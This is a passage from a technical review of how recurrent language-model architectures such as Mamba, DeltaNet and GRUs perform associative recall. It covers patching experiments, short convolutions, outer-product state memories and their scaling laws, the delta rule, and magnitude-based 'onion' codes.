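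Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena use direct retrieval. The first layer stores the key-value pairs in its recurrent state or filters. When the query C arrives, the same layer retrieves the value 3 and writes it into the hidden state at the query, so the second layer already receives the answer. Restoring the hidden state at the query recovers the answer, but restoring it at the key or the value has no effect because no later step reads those states.

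One Mamba model, at width 32, was an exception. Restoring its state at the key brought the probability back to 70.9%, close to the intact model's 74.4%, so this model did its retrieval in the second layer.

If direct retrieval happens in one layer, a one-layer model should be able to do it. Arora and colleagues' one-layer Mamba reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the two-layer version. Three-layer Mamba and Hyena models usually still retrieved in the first layer.

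This also affects how to enlarge a model. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained Mamba to copy a string of tokens, a related test of memory. With 12 layers and a width of 1,024, it scored 0%. Doubling the layers brought the model to 150 million parameters and raised the score to 16%. Widening the 12-layer model to 1,408 gave it the same number of parameters but raised the score to 100%. A transformer with 150 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 1,024 also scored 100%.

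### Inside Mamba's layer

Restoring states between layers can show which layer performs direct retrieval, but not how that layer joins the key C to its value 3. Arora and colleagues suspected that the join happens in the short convolution, whose default window is four tokens.

They first retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions. It learned the task with a window of two tokens or more, but scored close to zero with a window of only the current token or with no convolution. Based also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long filter. Hyena has a short convolution too and still scored only 30%, so a short convolution may not be enough by itself.

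They then intervened inside the layer, corrupting the key and restoring only the convolution's output at one position. If the convolution worked like the first layer of a transformer, restoring its output at the 3 should have brought the answer back. It did so in only one of the ten trained Mamba models whose performance was better than negligible. In the other nine, the information about C had moved to the F, the key of the next pair.

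With the default window, the convolution at the F mixes the vectors of 2, C, 3 and F, so a single vector contains both halves of the pair and the state space part can write them into the state together. A two-token window at the F would cover only the 3 and the F, so models that succeeded with that window presumably joined the pair at the 3.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, since it first joins the key to its value and then retrieves the value. On this account, Mamba uses a different component from attention to join the pair, and the joined pair exists only inside one layer instead of remaining in the hidden states for the next layer.

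### Recall over a tree

In the standard task, the value always follows its key, so a fixed window can find it. In ordinary language, the distance between them can vary. If a text says that John had chicken and Mary had pork, a reader can work out who ate the chicken, but there could easily be more words between "John" and "chicken".

Arora and colleagues designed a task called Associative Treecall to test this. A random grammar generates nested strings. Each rule produces up to five symbols, and the last counts as the parent of the others. Given a symbol, the model must return its parent, which may be several positions away. The vocabulary has 20 symbols.

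Attention and Based again joined the pair at the value, as did BaseConv, which could learn this task. The other architectures retrieved the value directly. Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture at every width, although its convolution has a short window and fixed weights.

Removing Mamba's convolution caused the largest change. Without it, Mamba had scored almost zero on the standard task, but here it reached 93.4% at width 256, ahead of Based (92.2%) and BaseConv (89.7%). Restoring the state at the value now recovered the answer. This version of Mamba had learned two-layer induction like a transformer, with state space layers doing both steps.

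Models succeed at this task partly by memorising the grammar. Because the same grammar generated every string, some pairings were more likely than others, and models scored well above zero even when the key was corrupted. A one-layer attention model, which cannot perform induction, reached 74.7%, compared with 96.3% for two layers. When Arora and colleagues excluded 20% of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training, the attention model scored 95.6% on pairs included in training and 68.1% on the excluded ones.

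### Does Mamba need its convolution?

Okpekpe and Orvieto reached a different answer on the standard task. In more than 3,000 training runs, attention worked at a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena worked only within a narrow range that a coarse search can miss. With careful tuning, a one-layer Mamba scored 99% with its convolution and 98% without it. It also scored 98% when they instead removed the gate, or reduced the block to its state space part followed by an ordinary feed-forward layer.

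Adding a convolution to a one-layer attention model raised its score from 2% to 99%. Applying the convolution only to the key vectors or only to the value vectors worked equally well, but applying it only to the query vectors left the score at 2%. The key-vector result is easy to explain because the key vector at the 3 already contains information about the C, so one layer is enough. With a convolution on the query vectors alone, the key and value vectors at the 3 contain no information about the C.

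A state space layer might join a pair without a convolution because its update depends on the current token. When the 3 arrives, the layer multiplies the old state, which contains a trace of C, by a matrix computed from the 3, so the result depends on both tokens. Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute the recall to the state space part, but they measured only accuracy and training curves and did not trace the joining step.

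The two studies also trained under different conditions. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, at widths up to 2,048. Arora and colleagues trained for 16 epochs at widths up to 256. Their sweep of learning rates covered three orders of magnitude but could still have missed good values. A model that fails after losing a component may only be harder to train without it.

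*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a September 2026 preprint by Julian Boesch and Andrew Wee, tries to separate the components. It has not had peer review, and its models are tiny, with one layer, a width of 32 and about 29,000 parameters. Boesch and Wee gave every recurrent model the same memory of 1,024 numbers and changed one component at a time:

- a four-token convolution, present or absent;
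- the transition, the rule that updates the state. A diagonal transition rescales each entry by its own factor or by one factor shared with others, while a rank-1 transition can also erase what the state holds for one particular key;
- decay, which shrinks the whole state a little at each token.

The table gives recall in percent on prompts with 32 pairs, first at one learning rate for all models and then at the best rate for each. A dash marks a missing score. RWKV-7 is another recurrent architecture. The Mamba-2 row is for Boesch and Wee's own implementation.

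| Recurrent model | No convolution, shared rate | Convolution, shared rate | No convolution, tuned | Convolution, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet with decay | 51.8 | 98.3 | 87.0 | 99.9 |
| RWKV-7, rank-1 transition | 65.3 | 99.2 | – | 100.0 |
| RWKV-7, diagonal transition | 39.0 | 95.8 | – | 99.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1 | 59.2 | 17.2 | – |

At the shared rate, the convolution added 47 points to DeltaNet and 44 to Mamba-2, more than any other component. Tuning reduced the gain for DeltaNet to 13 points, which supports Okpekpe and Orvieto's view that much of the apparent need for a convolution is a training problem. Tuning did not help Mamba-2, whose best score without the convolution was 17.2%. But this implementation of Mamba-2 trained worse than the official one, which scored 86.7% with the same amount of memory and 95.5% after tuning, so the result is weak evidence about real Mamba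 models.

The choice of transition mattered much less once a convolution was present. The rank-1 version of RWKV-7 beat the diagonal one by 26 points without a convolution, by 3 points with one, and by almost nothing after tuning. Decay had no measurable effect. In the first three training runs it appeared to lower the score by 32 points, but over 20 runs DeltaNet scored 56.1% without decay and 51.8% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The preprint's discussion section still cites the 32-point drop, which its later data contradict.

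Boesch and Wee also checked that the scores reflected real recall. They shuffled the pairs in the test prompts and counted how often the models still gave the old value. The trained models rarely did.

Short convolutions make recall easier to learn in all three studies. Whether a recurrent model can recall values without one seems to depend on its update rule, width and training. Arora and colleagues' interventions are the most direct evidence that a network with a convolution uses it to join a key to its value.

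*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same division of labour in a different task. Its small Mamba models read a number followed by two tokens for operations on it, and had to output the result. Zeroing the state space part's connections from these three tokens to later ones barely changed the output. Replacing the convolution's outputs with those from a prompt with a different pair of operations changed the answer to match that prompt. Because the three tokens were adjacent, the convolution could reach them all, so the result does not show how Mamba recalls over a distance.

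Joining tokens with a convolution also has a drawback. Each position in the window has its own weight, so the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 produce different mixtures. Chen and colleagues asked models to match a sequence with its reversal among several candidates. Transformers did this easily, but Mamba did not. Mamba improved greatly when the researchers let the state space part also read the unmixed tokens, along with position information.

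### Four pairs and a long distraction

A network that can join a pair may still lose it before the query arrives. Boesch and Wee tested two-layer models on sequences that began with only four pairs, followed by irrelevant tokens in the same format and then the query. The same kinds of recurrent models that had stored up to 32 pairs scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in all 45 runs, where chance is 1.9%, at sequence lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. Attention scored 100% every time.

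Lack of space doesn't easily explain this pattern, since the models had held far more pairs before. Gradual forgetting would lower scores at greater lengths, but the scores were flat. Boesch and Wee propose that the models never learned what to ignore. Each irrelevant token writes to the state and disturbs the stored pairs, and the only training signal is one answer at the end of the sequence, which does little to teach the network which earlier tokens to store.

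They tested this by changing only the training. In each training batch they drew the distance between the pairs and the query at random, from zero up to the maximum, and they always tested at the maximum. One model that had scored 2.1% reached 100%, so its architecture could not have been the obstacle.

However, the method was not reliable. Seven of ten runs with different random starting weights passed 80%, compared with one of ten when the models trained on more queries per sequence but always at full distance. The successful models also read the sequence in both directions, unlike a normal language model. When models read only forwards and trained with both random distances and the additional queries, five of ten runs succeeded.

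Longer sequences needed a more careful schedule for increasing the distance. At 256 tokens, training with random distances failed in all nine attempts, while gradually increasing the distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, increasing the distance on a time-based schedule failed in all six runs, while increasing it only when the model's accuracy stayed above 60% succeeded in all six.

The convolution mattered in a harder version of the task, where the irrelevant pairs reused the real keys with new values and the model had to return the original value. When the distance increased gradually during training, nine of ten runs succeeded with a convolution and none of ten without. Boesch and Wee also report in a companion paper that similar schedules helped language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they had converted from transformers into recurrent models. Those models still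 scored at chance on tokens outside their training range, so they had learned to recall particular symbols rather than to recall in general.

### Pretrained models and hybrids

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the same steps in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and two state space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Llamba is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama.

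Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The model must answer with the letter of the right option, so it needs recall from the prompt as well as knowledge. They removed layers from the end of Llama until the score collapsed, then kept only one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer. This reduced model scored 66.3%. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing, while scores on tests of knowledge stayed at 39%.

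Bick and colleagues call the two kinds of head gather heads and aggregate heads. A gather head collects the tokens of one segment, such as "B. Access Point", into the hidden state of its last token, often a line break. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer gives most of its weight to the line break of the right option and copies the information stored there. In a list of entries such as "scallops:84", the line break after the entry holds both the key and the value, so the pair is joined at a token after the value, much as the small Mamba models joined it at the next key.

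They confirmed that these heads also recall from such lists. With 20 entries, the full Llama model scored 85.6%, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. The score fell less than it did on the reduced model, so other heads must perform part of the same function.

Restricting the state space models to a few heads and only the connections needed for gathering and aggregating did not lower their MMLU scores. Falcon-Mamba's critical heads were in layers 35 and 36 of 64. Llamba's were in layers 16 and 17, the same as Llama's, but Llamba had learned from Llama, so this match is weak evidence that the two architectures find the same solution independently, and Falcon-Mamba is better evidence.

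The state space heads were less precise, however. They spread their weights over neighbouring tokens, and the models that used them needed more heads. The reduced Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and state space models use the same mechanism, which contradicts Arora and colleagues' distinction between induction and direct retrieval. They attribute the disagreement to the difference between small models trained on synthetic tasks and large models trained on text. The disagreement is smaller on the tree task, where Mamba learned two-layer induction when it had no convolution. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may explain what Bick and colleagues saw. Text resembles the tree task in that related words can be any distance apart, and a window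 of four tokens often cannot cover an entire answer option.

In models that mix the two kinds of layer, attention does the aggregation. Zamba2-7B has one attention layer for every six Mamba-2 layers, and disabling the aggregating function of nine attention heads lowered its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at 70%. Bick and colleagues also built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to copy the matching layer of Llama. This version scored 33% on MMLU. Replacing one of its layers with Llama's original usually changed the score little or lowered it, but replacing layer 17 raised it to 50%, and replacing only two heads in that layer produced the whole gain.

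In a follow-up, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used this to design smaller hybrids. They ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much recall suffered without each one, kept the top ten, replaced the others with state space heads and trained the result to imitate the original. Accuracy on lists of keys and values was 13.2% with no attention heads, 99.0% with ten and 99.3% in the original. On a group of benchmarks that depend on recall, the ten-head model reached 95% of the original's average score. The choice of layers also mattered. Keeping all the heads in layers 4, 9 and 14 gave 95.5% of the original's score, while keeping those in layers 1, 6 and 11 gave 82.1%.

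*HydraHead* (2026) reports a similar concentration in another transformer, Qwen3-1.7B. Only 29 of its 448 heads were critical for recall from long texts, and 407 had so little effect that a recurrent component could replace them.

The recurrent part still contributes to recall in these hybrids. With 20 attention heads in place, Bick and colleagues reduced the size parameter of the state space layers from 64 to 8, and accuracy on the key-value lists fell from 99.3% to 90.0%. At size 4 it was 72.6%. Removing heads one at a time showed that five of the 492 state space heads were also important for recall. All of these hybrids had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the ranking came from a synthetic list task, which may miss heads needed for recall that combines several facts.

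## How does a state of fixed size hold many pairs at once?

After a recurrent network joins C to 3, it has to store the pair in a state that already holds other pairs and has no separate slot for each. The standard method adds every pair to one table of numbers and relies on the geometry of the keys to retrieve the right value.

### Adding pairs into one table

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces this method to the correlation matrix memories that Kohonen described in 1972. Each key is a vector *k* of *N* numbers and each value is a vector *v* of *D* numbers. Their outer product *vk*ᵀ is a table with *D* rows and *N* columns, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of *v* times the *j*th number of *k*. The state *S* is the sum of these tables over all *n* stored pairs:

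*S* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ

To read the state, the network multiplies it by a query vector *q*:

*Sq* = *v*₁(*k*₁·*q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*q*) + … + *v*ₙ(*k*ₙ·*q*)

Each value comes back multiplied by the overlap, or dot product, between its key and the query. If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to *k*₂ returns exactly *v*₂. *CARVE* (2026) proves that the maximum number of orthogonal pairs a state can hold is the smaller of *D* and *N*. Beyond that number, other values leak into the answer in proportion to their keys' overlap with the query. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) counts this as an advantage because recall gets worse gradually, while some other memories drop whole entries when full.

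Suppose the state stores the pairs "A 2" and "C 3". Let the value vectors be (1, 0) for 2 and (0, 1) for 3, and let the key vectors be (0.1, 0.995) for A and (1, 0) for C. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.1. The pair A 2 adds a table with rows (0.1, 0.995) and (0, 0) to the state, and the pair C 3 adds one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The state then has rows (0.1, 0.995) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by the key for C gives (0.1, 1), which is the vector for 3 plus a tenth of the vector for 2, so the network would still answer 3.

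If all values were perpendicular, adding pairs with different values would do little harm, because each wrong value would score 0.1 however many there were. In a network with fewer dimensions than tokens, the values cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap too. Suppose any two values overlap by 0.1 or −0.1. Each stored pair with the wrong key and the wrong value then raises or lowers the score of any given token by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

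In the worst case, all these errors have the same sign, and a hundred pairs add 1.0 to a wrong token's score, as much as the right token gets. Typically the signs are mixed and the errors mostly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of pairs. A hundred pairs then add about 0.1, and it takes 10,000 to reach 1.0.

### The circuit in Mamba

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, argue that Mamba learns a memory of this kind. They removed parts of a one-layer Mamba until only those it needed for multi-query recall were left. On prompts with 16 pairs, accuracy stayed at 100% without layer normalisation, the decay of the state, the gate and the non-linear function after the convolution. The remaining model consists of a two-token convolution followed by outer-product writes. On the prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", its circuit works as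 follows:

1. **Embedding.** A matrix *E* turns each token into a vector of *D* numbers.
2. **Shifted copies.** The layer makes two copies of each vector, and the convolution delays one of them by a position. At the 3, the layer has the vectors for C and 3 side by side.
3. **Compressed keys.** A second matrix *F* shortens the delayed vector from *D* numbers to *N*. At the 3, this gives the key for C.
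4. **Writing.** The layer adds the outer product of the vector for 3 and the key for C to the state.
5. **Matching.** At the final C, the layer applies *F* to the copy that it did not delay, which gives a query equal to the key it stored for C. Multiplying the state by this query returns roughly the vector for 3.
6. **Read-out.** The transpose of *E* compares the result with the vector of every token, and the token with the highest score is the answer.

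The circuit would be exact if every token had its own dimension in both the keys and the values. The state would then be a grid with a 1 for each stored pair and a 0 everywhere else. But with 1,024 tokens, this grid would have more than a million entries, even if the prompt contained only 16 pairs.

### Why so few dimensions are enough

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why a much smaller table can work. It states that a linear map can move any set of vectors into a space with far fewer dimensions and keep all their dot products nearly the same. The required number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. For *m* vectors and a tolerance ε, *c*·ln *m*/ε² dimensions are enough, where *c* is a constant, and the map changes each dot product by at most ε times the product of the two vectors' lengths. The proof is that a map drawn at random has a positive chance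 of working for all the vectors at once, so a suitable map must exist.

Koren and colleagues apply the lemma twice, once to the *D*-dimensional values and once to the *N*-dimensional keys. Tokens that were exactly perpendicular in the grid become nearly perpendicular in the smaller spaces. If εᵥ and εₖ are the largest overlaps among values and keys, the circuit answers every single-query prompt with *n* pairs correctly as long as

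εᵥ + εₖ + 2*n*·εᵥεₖ < ½.

The factor of 2 is there because the convolution also joins each value to the next key, so the layer writes "3, then F" as well as "C, then 3".

With overlaps of 0.1, this guarantee covers 14 pairs. For 1,024 tokens, Koren and colleagues' version of the lemma requires keys and values to have 4·ln 1,024/0.01, or about 2,770, dimensions each, more than the 1,024 needed to give each token its own dimension. For 50,000 tokens it requires about 4,330, far fewer than one per token. The guarantee is so demanding because it has to hold for the least favourable prompt.

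Koren and colleagues describe the learned projections as linear hash functions. A hash table computes where to store an item from the item's key, then repeats the computation to find the item later. Ordinary hash functions send similar keys to unrelated places, but some, including Johnson–Lindenstrauss maps, preserve similarity. Mamba's layer hashes the key, stores the value under the result, then hashes the query in the same way and compares it with the hashed key. The analogy is imperfect because an ordinary hash table puts each item in one place, while this circuit spreads each pair over the whole state. All the keys therefore interfere slightly with one another, rather than two of them colliding outright.

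### The scaling laws

For typical prompts one can estimate the error directly. As with the random concept directions above, two random value vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√*D*, up or down, and two compressed keys by about 1/√*N*. A stored pair that matches neither the query nor the token being scored therefore adds noise with a variance of 1/(*ND*). The matching pair adds noise too, with a variance of 1/*D*, because the value it returns overlaps slightly with the vectors of other tokens. The total variance is

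σ² = *an*/(*ND*) + 1/*D* = (*an* + *N*)/(*ND*),

where *a* is the number of noisy writes per stored pair.

The right token scores about 1. Among *V* tokens, the highest score that arises from noise alone is typically about σ√(2 ln *V*), and recall succeeds if the right token's score is higher. This gives Koren and colleagues' formula for the probability of recall,

*p* ≈ Φ(√(*ND*/(*an* + *N*)) − √(2 ln *V*)),

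where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

For a single query, *a* is 1. In the multi-query task it is about 5/4, because the layer also writes the queries and the filler tokens between them into the state, and some of these look like new pairs. With random, untrained projections, *a* would be 2 for a single query and 3 in the multi-query task. Training lowers both values by giving key tokens and value tokens perpendicular subspaces, so that a write such as "3, then F" has no effect on the answer.

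With 1,024 tokens, 16 pairs, many queries, a width *D* of 64 and a state size *N* of 16, *an* is 20 and σ² is 36/1,024, so σ is 0.1875. The highest noise score is about 3.72 × 0.1875 = 0.70. The right token's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, so it exceeds the highest noise score with probability Φ(5.33 − 3.72) = Φ(1.61), or 95%. The table gives the formula's predictions, in percent, for this and three other sizes. The last column uses the constant that Koren and colleagues fitted to the complete Mamba model.

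| State size *N* | Width *D* | One query (*a* = 1) | Many queries (*a* = 5/4) | Many queries, complete Mamba (*a* = 5/8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 32.4 | 24.2 | 51.9 |
| 16 | 32 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 76.2 |
| 16 | 64 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 99.5 |
| 32 | 64 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.9 |

The predictions in the middle of this range are only approximate. The term √(2 ln *V*) is 3.72 here, but a finer approximation in the paper's appendix gives about 3.12, which would raise the prediction of 51.9% for many queries to about 74%.

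For recall to be likely, *ND* must be at least a fixed multiple of *n*·ln *V*. Doubling the number of pairs *n* doubles the required memory *ND*, while increasing the vocabulary *V* from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens adds only 30%. Increasing the state size *N* cannot remove all the noise, because the term 1/*D* does not depend on *N*. This limit resembles the retrieval ceiling that Zhang and colleagues derived.

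No fixed-size state can improve on this growth rate. Koren and colleagues argue that each of the *n* values is one of *V*/2 possibilities and so carries log₂(*V*/2) bits. The state must retain nearly all of these bits, since the query could be about any pair. At a fixed numerical precision, its size must therefore grow in proportion to *n*·log *V*, whatever the update rule.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found the same pattern in a different family of models. A linear attention layer with *S* numbers in its state could recall about *S*/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and *S*/36 with 32,768. The state needed per pair grew by 12.5%, close to the 15% expected if it grows with the logarithm of vocabulary size. Changing the width and the number of parameters made little difference at a fixed state size. At *S*/32, a state of 4,096 numbers holds 128 pairs,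 whereas a 64 by 64 table of the same size can hold only 64 orthogonal pairs exactly. The layer can exceed this limit because the right token only has to score highest, so some interference does no harm.

### Do trained models use this circuit?

One cannot compare trained weights directly with the circuit, because rotating the hidden vectors with one matrix and rotating them back with the next changes the weights but not the model's behavior. Koren and colleagues instead multiplied the weights into two combined matrices that such rotations leave unchanged. The first determines which stored tokens match the current one, and the second determines what a stored position contributes to the output. In the trained linear models, as the circuit predicts, the first matrix was close to zero except where it compared the current token with the token before a stored position, and the second was close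 to zero except for the token at the stored position itself.

The researchers also decoded the state, whose raw entries look like random numbers. They multiplied it on one side by the weights that turn the state into token scores, and on the other by the weights that turn tokens into queries. This gave a grid with a row for each possible value and a column for each possible key, with high entries at the pairs in the prompt. Decoding the values alone was not enough to recover the pairs. This counts against an earlier construction by Huang and colleagues, in which each key has its own column of the state, and supports the view that every pair is spread across all columns.

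This evidence is strong for the linear models. The decoding uses only the model's own weights, with no trained probe that might compute the pairs itself. Because the researchers had removed the non-linear parts, the two combined matrices give the model's output exactly, so the decoded grid is what the model uses.

The evidence for the complete Mamba is less direct. Its accuracy follows the same curve as the linear model's only if *a* is about half as large, and Koren and colleagues chose that value to fit the data rather than deriving it. They leave the role of the gate and the other non-linear parts to future work. A matching curve is weaker evidence than a decoded state, since other kinds of memory could need the same amount of space.

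The theory fits less well at larger scales. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and prompts of up to 4,000, accuracy still fell with the logarithm of the vocabulary, but 1.18 to 1.56 times as steeply as predicted. The published accuracies are also the best of three to five training runs, because the paper is about what a model can store, not how reliably it learns to store it. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results on learning rates showed that the gap between the two can be large in Mamba.

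Additional layers help the linear models by increasing the total state size. One layer with a state size of 12, two layers of 6 each, three of 4 and four of 3 all reached about 38% on one version of the task. But in Arora and colleagues' two-layer Mamba models, the first layer usually did all the retrieval. The two findings are compatible if a second layer contributes only when the first is too small for the task, though neither paper tests this.

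Koren and colleagues also gave pretrained Mamba-2 models lists such as "bxwgemhg=64304, qcfhfxbi=12277", each followed by one of its keys. At all four sizes, from 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model was the most accurate, but the accuracy of the other three did not follow their size order. These results match the theory's predictions only in general direction.

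### Overwriting with the delta rule

Purely additive writing fails when a key appears again with a new value. Koren and colleagues trained linear models on prompts in which each key had several values and the model had to return the last one. One-layer models did no better than picking one of the key's values at random, which gives 50% accuracy for two values, because the state held an equal mixture of them. Two-layer models solved the task. Koren and colleagues say the first layer can read the stored value, and the second can write the difference between the new value and the old one.

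The delta rule, which DeltaNet uses, makes this correction within a single layer. It first reads what the state holds for the key, then writes only the difference:

*S*′ = *S* + β(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ,

where the write strength β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the old value disappears and the new one replaces it.

Suppose the prompt now pairs C with 2. The state in the earlier example had rows (0.1, 0.995) and (1, 0). Adding the new pair in the ordinary way changes the answer for C to (1.1, 1), nearly a tie between 2 and 3. With the delta rule, the layer first reads the current answer for C, (0.1, 1), and subtracts it from the new value, (1, 0), to get (0.9, −1). Writing this difference under C changes the rows to (1, 0.995) and (0, 0), so C returns exactly (1, 0). The answer for A changes from (1, 0.1) to (1.09, 0) because A's key overlaps with C's by 0.1 and so receives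 a tenth of the correction.

A simpler way to forget is to shrink the entire state before each write. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) compares this method with the delta rule on a memory that stores two keys and receives a new value for one of them. With β = 0.5, both methods replace the old value with an equal blend of old and new. But shrinking also halves the value stored for the other key, while the delta rule leaves it unchanged if the two keys are perpendicular.

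Erasing works only if the key looks the same the second time, and it may not in running text, because a token's vector depends on its context. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) measured this in a simulated memory with 128-dimensional keys, which stored an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same key. The score was the answer's cosine similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. With the delta rule, it was 0.999 without noise, 0.738 at a noise level of 0.05 and 0.128 at 0.20. With additive writes, it stayed within 0.001 of zero at every level. The delta rule did better at every noise level, but with noisy keys much of the old value remained.

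In the standard recall task, no key repeats, so the delta rule has no old value to overwrite. It can still reduce interference by subtracting what the older pairs would contribute to the new key's answer. At full strength, the most recent pair is always recalled exactly, and any error is in the recall of older pairs.

### Why attention avoids the problem

Because a transformer keeps its pairs separate until the query arrives, it can apply a non-linear function, the softmax, to the overlaps before it sums the values. In the two-key example, the overlaps with the query are 1 and 0.1. If the model multiplies them by 10 before the softmax, the wrong pair receives a weight of about 0.0001. In the outer-product memory, that pair's weight is 0.1, and the network cannot reduce it afterwards because the state no longer holds the keys separately.

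An attention layer needs memory that grows with the text. With key and value vectors of 32 numbers each, it stores 4,096 numbers for a prompt of 64 tokens and 640,000 for one of 10,000. The recurrent models in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* stored 1,024 numbers for a prompt of any length. But recurrent models also need more memory for longer texts when they have to reproduce the entire text. As Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024) report in *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, Jelassi and colleagues showed that a state space model needs memory proportional to the length of the text times the logarithm of the vocabulary size to copy it correctly even half the time. Nishikawa and Suzuki prove that non-linear layers before and after a state space layer allow recall with very few parameters. Their result limits the number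 of trained weights, so it doesn't contradict the lower bound on the size of the state.

### A linear code for pairs

This memory is linear in the sense of Elhage and colleagues. Every possible pair has its own direction in the space of *D*-by-*N* tables, and the state is the sum of the directions of the pairs in the prompt. A fixed linear projection can test whether the state stores the value 3 under the key C. The overlap between two pairs is the overlap of their keys times the overlap of their values, so if both of those are 0.1, the pairs overlap by 0.01.

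The state holds pairs in superposition. With 512 keys and 512 values there are 262,144 possible pairs, but a table with *D* = 64 and *N* = 32 has only 2,048 dimensions. Interference stays manageable because a prompt contains only a few of the possible pairs. The vectors of the 1,024 tokens determine the direction for every pair, so the network does not have to learn each direction separately.

For a fixed query, the readout is linear in the state, but the layer is not linear in its input because it multiplies the state by a query that also comes from the prompt. Even Koren and colleagues' "linear" model is linear only in that it has no gates or activation functions.

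The capacity argument does not require a linear code. Sixteen values from a set of 512 carry 144 bits, while the complete state with *D* = 64 and *N* = 16 has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16-bit precision. This count includes the half of the state that the read-out ignores. A linear code uses the extra space to keep each pair readable with one multiplication and to tolerate small errors in the state. A network with less spare room might have to pack its items more tightly and tolerate less error.

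## Can a network store items by magnitude instead of by direction?

Csordás and colleagues found a magnitude code in small GRUs that is much more compact than Mamba's code. In these networks, a token's vector has roughly the same direction wherever the token appears in a sequence, and the vector's length encodes the token's position.

### The repeat task

Each network read a random sequence of one to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols, then a marker, and then had to repeat the sequence. During output, each token it produced became its next input, as in a language model. The task has no keys, but position plays a similar role, since the network must return the first token, then the second, and so on.

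Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of six widths on a million sequences and tested them on 5,000 others. Everything a network outputs after the marker has to come from its state at that point, so they edited this state according to three hypotheses about its layout and checked whether the output changed to match. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Width | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
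|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the sequence, no edit | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit assuming one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Edit assuming one subspace per pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit assuming one magnitude per position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

### Two searches for subspaces

They first hypothesized that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a form of distributed alignment search that also learns which rotated dimensions belong to which position. Suppose one input is "X d Y c" and another is "b 4 a 1". Copying the subspaces for the first and third positions from the second input's state into the first's should make the network output "b d a c".

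This edit worked at widths 512 and 1,024, and the way the gates close may explain why. In the widest network they close sharply, one group of dimensions after another, so each group keeps the token that was current when its gates closed. The paper's introduction also lists width 128 among the networks with a separate subspace for each position, but the edit succeeded only 1% of the time at that width.

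The next hypothesis was that the state stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "b d", "d a" and "a c", each in its own subspace. After producing d, the network can find the pair that begins with d and produce its other member. This explains the network of width 256 and about half of the behaviour at width 128. It cannot be the whole mechanism, because the networks also repeat sequences that contain d twice, where the pairs leave the token after d ambiguous. At widths 48 and 64, neither kind of subspace edit worked.

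### Writing with slowly closing gates

In the network of width 64, the gates close gradually and nearly all together. If the candidate vector *u* in the GRU update, (1 − *z*)·*h* + *z*·*u*, depends only on the current token, then each token enters the state scaled by the gate *z*, and each later step multiplies it by that step's 1 − *z*. With gates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for three successive tokens, the final scales are 0.89, 0.099 and 0.01, so the length of each token's vector encodes its position.

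A state of two numbers is enough to show how the network can get the tokens back. Let there be four symbols with the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −1), and let the scales for the three positions be exactly 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The state for the sequence "b a c" is (0, 1) + (0.1, 0) + (−0.01, 0) = (0.09, 1). Output then proceeds as follows:

1. The output layer compares the state with each symbol's vector. The scores are 1 for b, 0.09 for a, −0.09 for c and −1 for d, so the network outputs b.
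2. The b returns as the next input, and the network subtracts it at scale 1. The state becomes (0.09, 0), and a now has the highest score, 0.09.
3. The a returns, and the network subtracts it at scale 0.1. The state becomes (−0.01, 0), and c has the highest score.

Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, hence the name onion representation. The two numbers distinguish all 64 possible sequences of three symbols, whereas giving each symbol its own direction at each position would take 12 directions. A repeated symbol can still be stored because its direction enters the sum twice, at different scales.

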